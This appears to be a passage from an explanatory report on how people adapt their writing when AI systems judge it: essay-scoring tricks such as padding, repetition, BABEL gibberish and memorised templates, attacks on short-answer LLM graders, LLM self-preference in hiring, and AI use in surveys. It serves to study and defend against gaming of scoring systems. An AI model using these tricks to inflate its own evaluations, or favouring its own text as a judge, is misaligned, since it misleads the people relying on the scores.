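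The usual questions about faking are whether applicants told fictional stories, invented accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences. Someone who reads out a chatbot's polished account of a real project could truthfully answer no to all of them. The AI grader in the experiment by Avery and colleagues would also have trouble detecting this, because it analysed only the transcript. A person watching the video might see the applicant's eyes moving across the screen.

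### Whether the scores still predict performance

The hiring results from the Philippines are encouraging for AI interviewers, but they aren't evidence about AI scores, because recruiters graded all the interviews.

Avery and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of AI grading. Their program was trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. It graded every completed interview in the study, regardless of who the applicant had expected to grade it, and professional recruiters graded the same interviews separately. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had changed job or role, who had found work after being unemployed, and who held a senior position.

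None of these outcomes measures job performance. People who interview well with one employer will tend to interview well with others, so a score could predict who gets hired elsewhere even if it partly measures self-presentation. In that case, the score would be a worse guide to job performance than the LinkedIn results suggest.

In the first experiment with explained and unexplained criteria, the interview platform's program analysed applicants' faces and gave each an "affinity" score, meant to reflect traits such as trustworthiness and cooperation. People who expected an AI with unexplained criteria averaged 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for those who expected a human. The group that reported making up the most therefore scored highest on a score meant partly to reflect trustworthiness. Human evaluators working alone tended to give these applicants lower scores. When they could see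 the AI's scores, they anchored on them and discounted their own judgement, so adding a human reviewer did not reliably correct the AI's error.

To find out whether adapted answers make scores less predictive of job performance, an employer would have to tell a random half of applicants that an AI will grade them, hire people without looking at the scores, and then compare how well the scores predict later performance in each half. Avery and colleagues came closest to this test. They varied what applicants expected and used one program to grade everyone, but they tracked people's careers rather than how well they did their jobs.

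## Writing to the features a scoring program counts

The program that graded interviews for Avery and colleagues was trained on marks that experts gave to earlier interviews. Automated essay scoring, in which a program marks written answers, usually works the same way, and people have been trying to outwit it for much longer. Ellis Page developed the first system in the 1960s. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), Page accepted that a computer could not judge whether a student had chosen apt words. But it could count the words in an answer that were not on a list of common words, and Page thought students with better diction would probably use more of these less common words. The count was a proxy for the construct, apt word choice.

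### How a program learns to mark essays

The best-documented scoring program is e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS also runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. E-rater turns an essay into a set of numbers, called features. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists twelve, including grammar errors, the rarity and length of the words, and the variety of the sentences. Some features are simpler than their names suggest. Perelman notes that e-rater calculates "development" and "organization" from the number of sections in an essay and their average length.

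The developers then collect essays that people have already marked and use linear regression to choose a weight for each feature, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the human mark. To mark a new essay, the program extracts the same features, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. The essay's argument has little effect on the total. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that content accounted for only 1 to 6 percent of the variation in scores from Criterion, a classroom program based on e-rater.

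Even so, the scores agree well with human marks. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) fitted e-rater's weights on some essays and then scored others. On GRE essays that argue for a position, e-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with one human rater's marks, while two human raters had a correlation of 0.74 with each other. On essays that evaluate someone else's argument, the figures were 0.76 and 0.79. An earlier version predicted the quality of students' other writing less well than a human reader did. In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000), one human reader's marks on the test had a correlation of 0.31 with the marks trained raters gave to samples of the same students' undergraduate work, compared with 0.24 for e-rater's scores.

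### Why agreement on past essays says little

Suppose that a careful human reader would judge the quality of an essay as Q = L + 2R, where L is length and R is reasoning. Suppose also that students who reasoned better wrote more, so that L and R were equal in every past essay. Then Q = 3L for those essays, and a program that counts only length, with the score S = 3L, matches the human marks exactly. The scores S = 3R and S = L + 2R would match them too. The developer can't tell from the past essays which formula is right, and uses length because a computer can easily count it.

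A student who knows the formula has four units of effort, and each unit can add either one unit of length or one unit of reasoning.

| How the student spends the effort | L | R | Program's score, S = 3L | Quality, Q = L + 2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All on length | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| All on reasoning | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

A student who puts all their effort into length doubles the score but makes the essay a third worse. Putting all of it into reasoning produces the best essay, but the scoring program gives no credit for that effort.

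Real programs count more than one feature, and length and reasoning are never perfectly correlated, so the gaps are smaller in practice. But features that went with good writing in past essays may still stop doing so once students write for the program, as Goodhart's law predicts. Testing the program on new essays from the same pool would not reveal this problem, because length and reasoning rise together in those essays too. To detect it, the developer needs essays from people who know what the program counts and are trying to get a high score.

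### The attempt to stump e-rater

In an early ETS study, *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write GRE essays that would trick e-rater into scoring them higher or lower than they deserved. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. Two trained readers scored the essays on the usual scale of 1 to 6, without knowing what each writer was trying to do.

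The writers expected 30 of their 63 essays to score too high, and 26 of them did. Eight scored at least two points above the readers' average. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Rambling, illogical essays also scored too high if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Only 10 of the 24 attempts to push scores down worked. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by NCTE, an American association of English teachers, summarizes the study and says the underrated essays included ones with subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions. Across all the essays, the two readers' marks correlated at 0.82 with each other, but only at about 0.4 with e-rater's scores.

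Most test takers have neither these writers' expertise nor a description of the program. Some of the gap may also have arisen without any trick. If e-rater tends to give middling scores, as the same researchers had suggested, it would often overrate a bad essay slightly. That could account for the six essays that gained only half a point, but hardly for gains of two or three points. Powers and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human raters instead of scoring it.

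### BABEL and the reply from ETS

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, built the BABEL generator with three undergraduates in 2014. The program takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking gibberish full of long, rare words. They based it largely on published descriptions of e-rater's features and built it in four weekly meetings. Defenders of scoring programs often said that expert writers could fool them but students could not, and Perelman wanted to test this claim using a program with less understanding than any student.

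Perelman submitted BABEL essays to a website where people can pay to have e-rater score practice GRE essays. Of the 38 that received scores, 16 got the maximum of 6 and none scored below 4. A BABEL essay quoted in *BABEL Generator* includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Top-scoring essays received the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". Since all the essays were equally meaningless, their scores give a rough idea of how much length mattered. The three essays with fewer than 500 words all scored 4, while 14 of the 16 top scorers had between 950 and 999 words.

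A BABEL essay would not have earned a 6 on the real GRE, because a trained person also marks each essay. If that person's score and e-rater's disagree, a second person marks the essay and e-rater's score no longer counts.

Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, responded by generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and a 2016 version with new features, including one for coherence, gave only somewhat lower scores. They then trained a separate classifier on e-rater's features to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays it had not seen. Of more than 430,000 essays from real tests, it flagged fewer than a hundred, and human raters had given nearly all of those the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

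Perelman called this a solution to a problem that does not exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. He worried that students could learn the same tricks, such as padding and memorising long words. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write like BABEL, and say it is unclear whether an essay with only some nonsense would fool e-rater as well. They cite an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5 percent of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 percent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman fairly objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but the experiment is still evidence that a few memorised words gain a student little. BABEL combined rare words with clean grammar and great length, which is much harder for a person to do from memory in half an hour.

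### Keywords and memorised templates

Some programs are much easier to fool. In 2020, American schoolchildren found that Edgenuity, an online learning platform, was marking short answers by looking for keywords. According to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, the company's website said that in activities that used keywords, an answer with none of them got 0 percent and an answer with at least one got 100 percent. The historian Dana Simmons worked out the method by trial and error after her child got a mark of 50. The child then wrote two full sentences followed by a list of every word that might apply, and got full marks on every assignment. Teachers could check the program's marks, but students complained that teachers did not seem to do so.

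These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many pupils did this. But they rebut the argument that only experts can fool a scoring program. The children didn't need a technical description of the program, because they could submit an answer, see the mark within seconds and try something else.

Test takers cannot experiment like that in a high-stakes exam, so many memorise a template, an essay with gaps for the topic. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes the problem at the Pearson Test of English, a computer-scored test that people take to qualify for universities, jobs and residency. It quotes a template that begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and fits almost any question. Something similar may affect the GRE. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored essays from mainland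 China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages. Another possible reason, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the".

Templates are partly a response to high stakes, whether a person or a machine does the marking. Hughes and Clesham say that people can find them online for every high-stakes English test with an essay task, and that a single templated essay can look relevant even to an expert. Samant, Becker and colleagues explain in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) that a human rater often gives a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognises it only after reading nearly the same words several times. Other habits depend on beliefs about machines.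 In the speaking tasks, some people talk like a robot, speak unnaturally fast or imitate a British accent because they have heard that the scoring system prefers it. Hughes and Clesham say this advice rests on incorrect assumptions.

Since 2022, Pearson has used a program that compares each answer with known templates and gives it a zero if too much of it matches. In a check of 2,000 essays, two human raters agreed on 1,530. Of those, the program flagged only 16 that both raters had passed, and a review found a lot of template text in all 16. The program rarely flags an essay wrongly, but it misses many templated ones. In a small test by Samant and colleagues, a version of it caught 32 of 55 heavily templated essays and wrongly flagged none of the other 51.

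The share of answers that Pearson's detector flagged as templated rose after each update and then fell, while people on forums warned each other that the "algorithm had changed". Samant and colleagues read recent answers and found that test takers had switched to new templates rather than giving them up. Pearson has not published the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large these swings were.

### Measuring a program's susceptibility

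Developers can look for such weaknesses before test takers find them. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a way to put a number on them. The program first scores a set of real answers. The researchers then alter every answer with a trick that adds nothing to its content, such as repeating the whole text, and the program scores the altered versions. Its susceptibility to the trick is the average rise:

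susceptibility = average of (score of altered answer − score of original answer)

Tricks can work better together, so the researchers also search for the combination that raises scores the most. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), a patent on the method, gives results for three scoring programs and ten questions. The researchers repeated answers and added words from the question and academic-sounding words. On four of the questions, the best combination raised one program's scores by more than a point on average. Repeating the answer twice more, with no other trick, raised that program's scores by only 0.18 points and the other two programs' scores by less. According to Cahill and colleagues, Higgins and Heilman also found that a program's design does not show how susceptible it will be, so each program needs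 its own test.

The measure takes little work to calculate, and a developer could publish it next to the usual figures for agreement with human marks. But it covers only the tricks that someone has thought of, and it doesn't show how many people will use them. It is also accurate only if the alteration leaves the quality of the answer unchanged. In the example of the four units of effort, adding two units of length to every essay would raise the program's score by 6 and the true quality by 2, so only 4 of the 6 points would be undeserved. A developer would have to ask people to mark the altered answers as well to detect such a change in quality.

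### What language models fix

In newer scoring programs, neural networks learn their own features from the text. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) found that these programs scored human essays more accurately than older ones did, but gave essays written by GPT models scores 10 to 15 percent higher on average than human essays. The AI essays may simply have been better. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) studied how e-rater handles machine-written text, and ETS's *AI assisted writing implications for automated scoring* reports that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. Polished language has become a less reliable sign of careful thought, because a chatbot can produce it without careful thought behind it.

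A large language model can also do the marking. Given the question, the marking scheme and the student's answer, it returns a score without anyone having to fit weights to features. It handles outright gibberish fairly well. In *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, an education blogger asked ChatGPT to evaluate a passage from BABEL, a random text generator. ChatGPT called the text "semantically unstable" and pointed out that many words did not fit together, but it also credited an earlier BABEL passage with "strong philosophical ambition". This was one person's experiment and did not involve giving marks.

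*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural grader with GPT-4, now an old model, on short answers from medical exams. The neural grader finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and gives the same mark. It was almost perfect on real answers, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. But it accepted 43.5 percent of artificial answers that combined the right diagnosis with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's rules count as incorrect. GPT-4 accepted only 1 percent of these. However, GPT-4 accepted 11 percent of answers made of words copied from the question, while the neural grader accepted 6 percent. Copied words may have had only a slight effect on GPT-4's marking, since there were only 100 answers of each kind and GPT-4 wrongly accepted real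 answers at a rate of 6 percent.

The researchers could also repair the neural grader. After they trained it on examples of all three tricks, it accepted only 4.1 percent of the mixed answers. When they left mixed answers out of the training, it accepted 6.7 percent, so training on the other two tricks also protected against this one.

Current models can match human graders on ordinary exam answers. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had graded. The best setup, using one of Google's Gemini models, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61. That comparison favours the model, because averaging two marks cancels some of the graders' errors, but three setups also beat a human grader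 in a fairer test.

The results depended heavily on the examiner's instructions. The researchers added a three-sentence preamble telling the model to be harsh, including the words "Never give partial credit". Of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 14 became too inaccurate to use, and three of these gave almost every student zero. The leading closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became stricter but stayed usable. On a second exam, the same preamble made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate, mostly because those seven had been marking too generously. A little extra training on about 3,900 human-graded answers almost removed the problem in five small open models.

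The best way for a student to answer may therefore depend on a sentence in a prompt that the student never sees. Showing unfinished work could earn marks under one wording and nothing under another. Habibullah and colleagues did not test whether a student could change the marks by putting an instruction to the model in an answer. People had graded both exams, so the students were presumably writing for people. The high agreement with human marks therefore has the same limitation as e-rater's, because it comes from answers that nobody had adapted to the model.

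### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies adapt their writing similarly. American companies must file regular financial reports, and investors increasingly use programs to read them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that machine downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which gave programs a standard way to score a report's tone. After that, companies whose reports had many machine readers cut back on negative words compared with companies that had few. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* gives "restatement" as an example of a word companies now try to avoid.

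This is not an experiment, and companies with many machine readers differ from others in many ways. But the timing and the pattern across companies make it more likely that the machines are the cause. Cao and colleagues report in the published abstract that the effect was stronger among companies that had more to gain, such as those needing outside financing, or that faced less risk, such as that of being sued. They also found supporting evidence when they used the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that can judge tone from context, as a second event. Executives adapted their speech too. At companies with many machine readers, they sounded more positive and excited to software that analyses emotion in the voice.

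Students mostly add features they think will earn points, while these companies leave out words that would lower their scores. Human investors read the same reports, so wording chosen for the programs also changes what people learn about the company.

### When adapting improves the writing

Not all of this is cheating. A student who proofreads because spelling counts, or practises clear paragraphs for a program, may write better essays for any reader. Hughes and Clesham point out that an essay without any stock phrases such as "in conclusion" would be harder to follow. Defenders of e-rater also argue that students who write fluently have more attention left for the argument. Perelman replies that the research behind this claim was mostly on young children, for whom spelling and handwriting take effort, and may not apply to adults who type.

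Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can encourage improvement rather than gaming. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises certain features, and the evaluator sees only the features. They considered rules under which a higher value on a feature never lowers the score. Such a rule can get people to put their effort into a chosen activity only if no other use of effort would produce at least as much of every feature with less effort. When this condition is met, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

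In the example with four units of effort, the program measures only length, which reasoning does not increase, so no rule based on length can reward reasoning. Suppose the program could also count the objections an essay answers, E, and each unit of reasoning effort produced one. With the score S = L + 2E, four units of reasoning would earn 8 points and four units of length would earn 4, so the student would score highest by reasoning. But if the student could memorise stock objections with half the effort per objection, and the program could not distinguish them from real ones, four units of memorising would earn 16. Changing the weights would not help, because memorising would still produce twice as many objections as reasoning for the same effort. The evaluator would need a new feature that memorising does not raise so easily.

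Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a version in which the same effort produces different results for different people. A more complicated rule can then do better than a weighted sum. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes research by Harris and colleagues on people who face the same evaluation repeatedly. If real improvement lasts from one round to the next but the benefit of gaming does not, the evaluator can encourage more kinds of useful effort than in a single round.

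Pearson's updates may have an effect like this, because they can make a memorised template useless by the next sitting, while any English a test taker has learned still helps. Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly tell people that a template alone will not earn a high score, and that they must write about the actual question in correct English. The researchers give no figures for how common this advice has become or whether test takers follow it.

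## Effort, outside help and fear of detection in writing judged by AI

Students who pad an essay to get a higher score from a scoring program have to do extra writing. Other people may respond to AI scrutiny by taking less care over the work or having a chatbot do it. Almog and colleagues looked for both of these responses in their experiment with online workers.

In November 2024, the researchers recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers told 105 of them, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would evaluate their captions, and told the other 103 that a graduate would. Neither group knew about the other. The instructions asked for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate. Everyone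 earned $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its image.

Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with three graduate students, so employers have a financial reason to prefer AI. Both ChatGPT and the students graded every caption out of 9, regardless of which evaluator the writer had expected. The table shows the average grades.

| | Writers expecting a human | Writers expecting ChatGPT |
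|---|---|---|
| Length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Marks from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Marks from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

### Longer captions of doubtful quality

People who expected ChatGPT to read their captions wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. Pasting accounts for the time they saved. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as captions with it, and once the researchers adjusted for pasting, the two groups took about the same time. So there is no sign that people who typed their own captions rushed because an AI would read them.

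ChatGPT gave lower marks to the captions that people had written for it. The graduate students gave those captions slightly higher marks on average, although only two of the three did so. Much of this disagreement comes from length. An extra 100 characters went with about 1 more point from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer on average, so the students should have marked them about 0.22 points higher. They marked them only 0.10 points higher, so at equal length these captions would have scored about 0.12 points lower. The same calculation for ChatGPT's marks widens the gap from 0.27 points to about 0.38. Almog and colleagues estimate the drop at equal length at 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, depending on the grader, which is a small effect.

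Holding length fixed also weakens the comparison, because the writers chose the length after learning who would judge them. Someone who writes 250 characters for ChatGPT might have written 230 for a person, so captions of equal length may come from different kinds of writers in the two groups. An employer who doesn't mind longer captions would find no loss of quality in the students' marks, though one who pays for tight, careful writing might find some.

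The researchers suspect that people kept their captions short for a human because they thought a human would want concise, polished writing. If so, that belief was wrong, since the human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

### Why people might try less hard for a machine

The researchers paid the bonus by rank because, with a fixed mark to reach, people who thought ChatGPT was a generous grader could have made less effort. A generous grader raises everyone's marks, but the same share of captions still wins, so beliefs about leniency can't explain why the two groups wrote differently. An earlier pilot that paid for reaching a fixed mark gave similar results.

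Even with ranking, effort may still depend on how accurately people expect the evaluator to judge captions. Someone who thinks ChatGPT can hardly tell a good caption from a mediocre one has little reason to polish a caption, because polishing would barely change the chance of a bonus. The experiment did not measure how accurate people expected each evaluator to be.

Almog and colleagues suggest a different motive: people may take more care when they hope for another person's approval. After the task, they asked people how happy a high score from their evaluator made them, leaving the money aside. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.41 for a human evaluator and 4.09 for ChatGPT. This difference doesn't show that the prospect of approval improved anyone's captions.

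### When outside help pays

Based on the reported averages, a caption took about 100 seconds to write without pasting and about 35 seconds with it. Someone who pasted all 20 captions could save more than 20 minutes of an average 75-minute session. Outside help is worthwhile when the time saved, plus any gain in marks, outweighs the risk of a penalty and the discomfort of passing off the work as one's own.

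The researchers did not restrict pasting, so the main deterrent was probably what the evaluator might think. This worry has some basis. Almog and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper in which evaluators of applications to a non-profit organisation marked down cover letters that seemed to be written with ChatGPT's help, although nobody had told them to. In the captioning experiment, however, people used the least outside help when writing for the graduate students, even though the students gave clearly higher marks to captions with pasted text and favoured them more than ChatGPT did.

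Pasting is only a rough sign of AI use, since people can paste their own notes or retype what a chatbot wrote. One participant only asked ChatGPT why a woman photographing a cupcake was holding a white umbrella. Pasting also doesn't explain the whole difference in quality. Among the pasted captions and among the rest, ChatGPT gave higher marks to the group that expected a human.

### Do LLM judges prefer text written by LLMs?

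An applicant who expects an AI reader might use a chatbot in case the AI favors AI-written prose. There is good evidence that this works in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common and had several LLMs write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each LLM then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, without seeing the rest of the résumé or being told which summary was its own.

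The researchers define the bias as the chance that a model picks its own version minus the chance that it picks the other one. After they adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and vocabulary, the bias against human-written summaries ran from 67 to 82 percent across the major models. A bias of 82 percent means that the model chose its own version 91 percent of the time and the applicant's 9 percent.

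In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. When models compared their own writing with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own summaries over those of Meta's Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference. Applicants therefore gain more reliably from using a chatbot at all than from guessing which one the employer uses.

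Some of the measured bias may be a fair judgement of quality, because word counts and tone scores capture only part of what makes a summary good. The models are also old now. Telling the model to ignore where a summary came from, or letting it vote alongside smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent.

Newer models show a similar pattern in fiction. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models write 20 each. People and an LLM judge then rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. The people rated the AI stories significantly higher on authenticity and level of detail, and found no significant difference on the other nine qualities. The LLM judge rated the AI stories higher on all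 11. The gap was small for creativity, where every AI story got a 5 and the human stories averaged 4.90, and larger for fluency, where the averages were 5.00 and 4.43.

The AI stories came from five models, so the judge can't simply have been recognising its own work. It may have favoured a style that many models share. But Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, and the human and AI stories answered different prompts, some of which may have suited their writers better than others.

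The features that LLM judges favour may also vary by task. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers preferred scientific papers written by LLMs. These papers had a more varied vocabulary and longer words than papers written by humans, but were shorter overall. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers.

Human readers often like LLM-polished writing too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with LLM-improved versions and tended to prefer the improved ones for clarity and excitement. They disagreed more about which version seemed trustworthy or authentic. A chatbot may therefore help a writer with both human and AI readers, so someone who uses one isn't necessarily adapting to an AI reader.

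### Survey answers from a chatbot

Nobody grades survey answers, and respondents usually earn the same whatever they write, so a chatbot mainly saves them effort. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 percent of people surveyed from a popular recruitment platform said they used LLMs to help answer open-ended questions.

The share of respondents who use AI to answer surveys depends heavily on where researchers recruit. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They suspected AI use if someone admitted it, both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted at least once per open question. By these signs, 8 percent of Prolific respondents had used an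 LLM, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. Both figures are estimates, because the researchers could not see what people did outside the survey page. About two fifths of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together.

Zhang and colleagues compared LLM-written answers with human ones from three studies done before ChatGPT's release. The LLM answers were more uniform and more positive, especially when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. A survey of attitudes towards immigrants that included such answers could miss both the hostility and the range of opinion.

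Xu and Malkin found the same uniformity in answers from real respondents. They asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Suspected LLM answers resembled one another more closely than the rest did, even though they had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. About 30 percent of the other respondents wanted their data deleted, compared with 11 percent of the suspected LLM users. The contrast was clearest in an attention-check question about whom people would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected LLM users, 16 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other respondents did.

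Only 67 percent of the suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the other respondents, so some of the suspected users had probably not read the survey closely. A researcher who judged the answers only on detail would still probably rate the chatbot answers higher.

### Bans, warnings and incentives

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort and may help. Xu and Malkin told 50 people on Prolific that they needed the real opinions of real people, and asked them to agree to work without AI. They suspected none of the 50 of using it, compared with four people (8 percent) in the group who weren't asked. A difference that small could easily be chance.

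Buschmann (2026) registered a larger experiment that may settle the question, *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*. In it, about 450 people write an ending to a short story after being allowed to use AI, forbidden to use it, or told nothing about it. He finished collecting the data in January 2026, but the registry lists no published results. Students' own accounts suggest that a ban would deter many people but far from all. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67 percent said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to.

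Blocking paste has a stronger effect but can make the answers worse. Almog and colleagues cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that about 30 percent of participants on Prolific used LLMs to summarise a text, and that restricting copying and pasting halved the rate. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent still used LLMs, far below 83.7 percent, though they had to use different signs to detect it. But 29 percent of respondents now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about how to combine data, so people who had planned to let a chatbot do the work did not necessarily start doing it themselves.

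Money can make people more candid about AI use. When Almog and colleagues asked people whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 of the 208 said yes. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-generated, and 29 people predicted that it would. Those 29 included 13 of the 26 people who had pasted text into nearly every caption, and 13 people who had never pasted. The two questions differ slightly, however, because someone who had written every word could still answer yes to the second if they expected the software to get it wrong.

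Requests not to use AI may work better on software than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested browser agents, which are programs that can fill out web forms on their own. When simply told to fill out the ordinary survey, Perplexity's agent finished it in all ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude in five. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Claude finished none of 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent finished seven. Google's Gemini did not finish any version of the survey.

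Researchers will struggle to spot the agents that do finish a survey. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) measured how often a detector ranks an AI answer as more suspicious than a human one, with 50 percent equal to chance. The best detectors scored 79 to 93 percent when an LLM wrote each answer from the question alone, but most scored between 50 and 65 percent when an agent imitated a particular person throughout the survey. Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Agents' answers varied less in length than people's, and agents filled in more optional questions. A simple measure of such habits averaged 75 percent.

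### How often detectors are wrong

Schools use AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text. These are also AI readers, but they judge a text's origin instead of its quality. In a 2025 survey reported by Fortune (2026), 43 percent of American public school teachers in grades six to twelve said they used detectors regularly, and another 27 percent said they had tried them.

AI detectors can flag human writing and miss AI writing. Fortune describes a study of 14 tools in which some wrongly flagged up to half of human writing. Overall, the tools misclassified about 20 percent of AI-written texts as human. That rose to 52 percent after someone edited the texts by hand, and to 71 percent after a program paraphrased them. Students who disguise AI text may therefore be less likely to be caught than those who submit it unchanged, and honest students can still be suspected.

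Editing the style of a text can change whether a detector judges it to be AI-written. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 pairs of documents from a professional editing service. Each pair contained a manuscript by a non-native English speaker and a version edited by a native speaker, so the style changed while the content and author stayed the same. Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged as AI ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A low share doesn't by itself make a detector good, because a detector that flags nothing would score 0. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others.

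### Writing under a detection warning

People who believe a detector will read their work may write differently, whether or not the detector is accurate. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested this with 21 people, mostly from his own network. Each wrote two short opinion pieces about remote work, one for and one against, with a chatbot available. A notice told 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and the other nine saw no notice.

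Most of the warned writers still used the chatbot, though a few hardly used it or wrote alone. Writers in both groups typically submitted text that closely matched something the chatbot had written. The warned writers spent longer on each piece, an average of 693 seconds compared with 571, and exchanged more messages with the chatbot. Measures of style, such as sentence length and use of "I", overlapped heavily between the groups.

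Tabach then showed 251 people pairs of pieces, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's piece 54.13 percent of the time. Tabach concludes that the warned writers' pieces seemed more human in some way that his measures of style had missed.

Twenty-one writers are too few to support that conclusion. Tabach also alternated the two conditions by participant number instead of assigning them at random. More importantly, his statistical test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same 41 pieces. One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose that person's two pieces 76 and 72 percent of the time. Without that writer's pieces, judges chose the warned writer in only 52.11 percent of comparisons, which halves the effect. The same test on the remaining 1,821 comparisons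 gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Excluding this person removes a real effect if the warning led them to write alone, but they may have planned to do so anyway.

There was also no penalty for using AI, whereas a student may face a disciplinary hearing. The threat of a real penalty could produce a larger or different change.

### Students who simplify their prose

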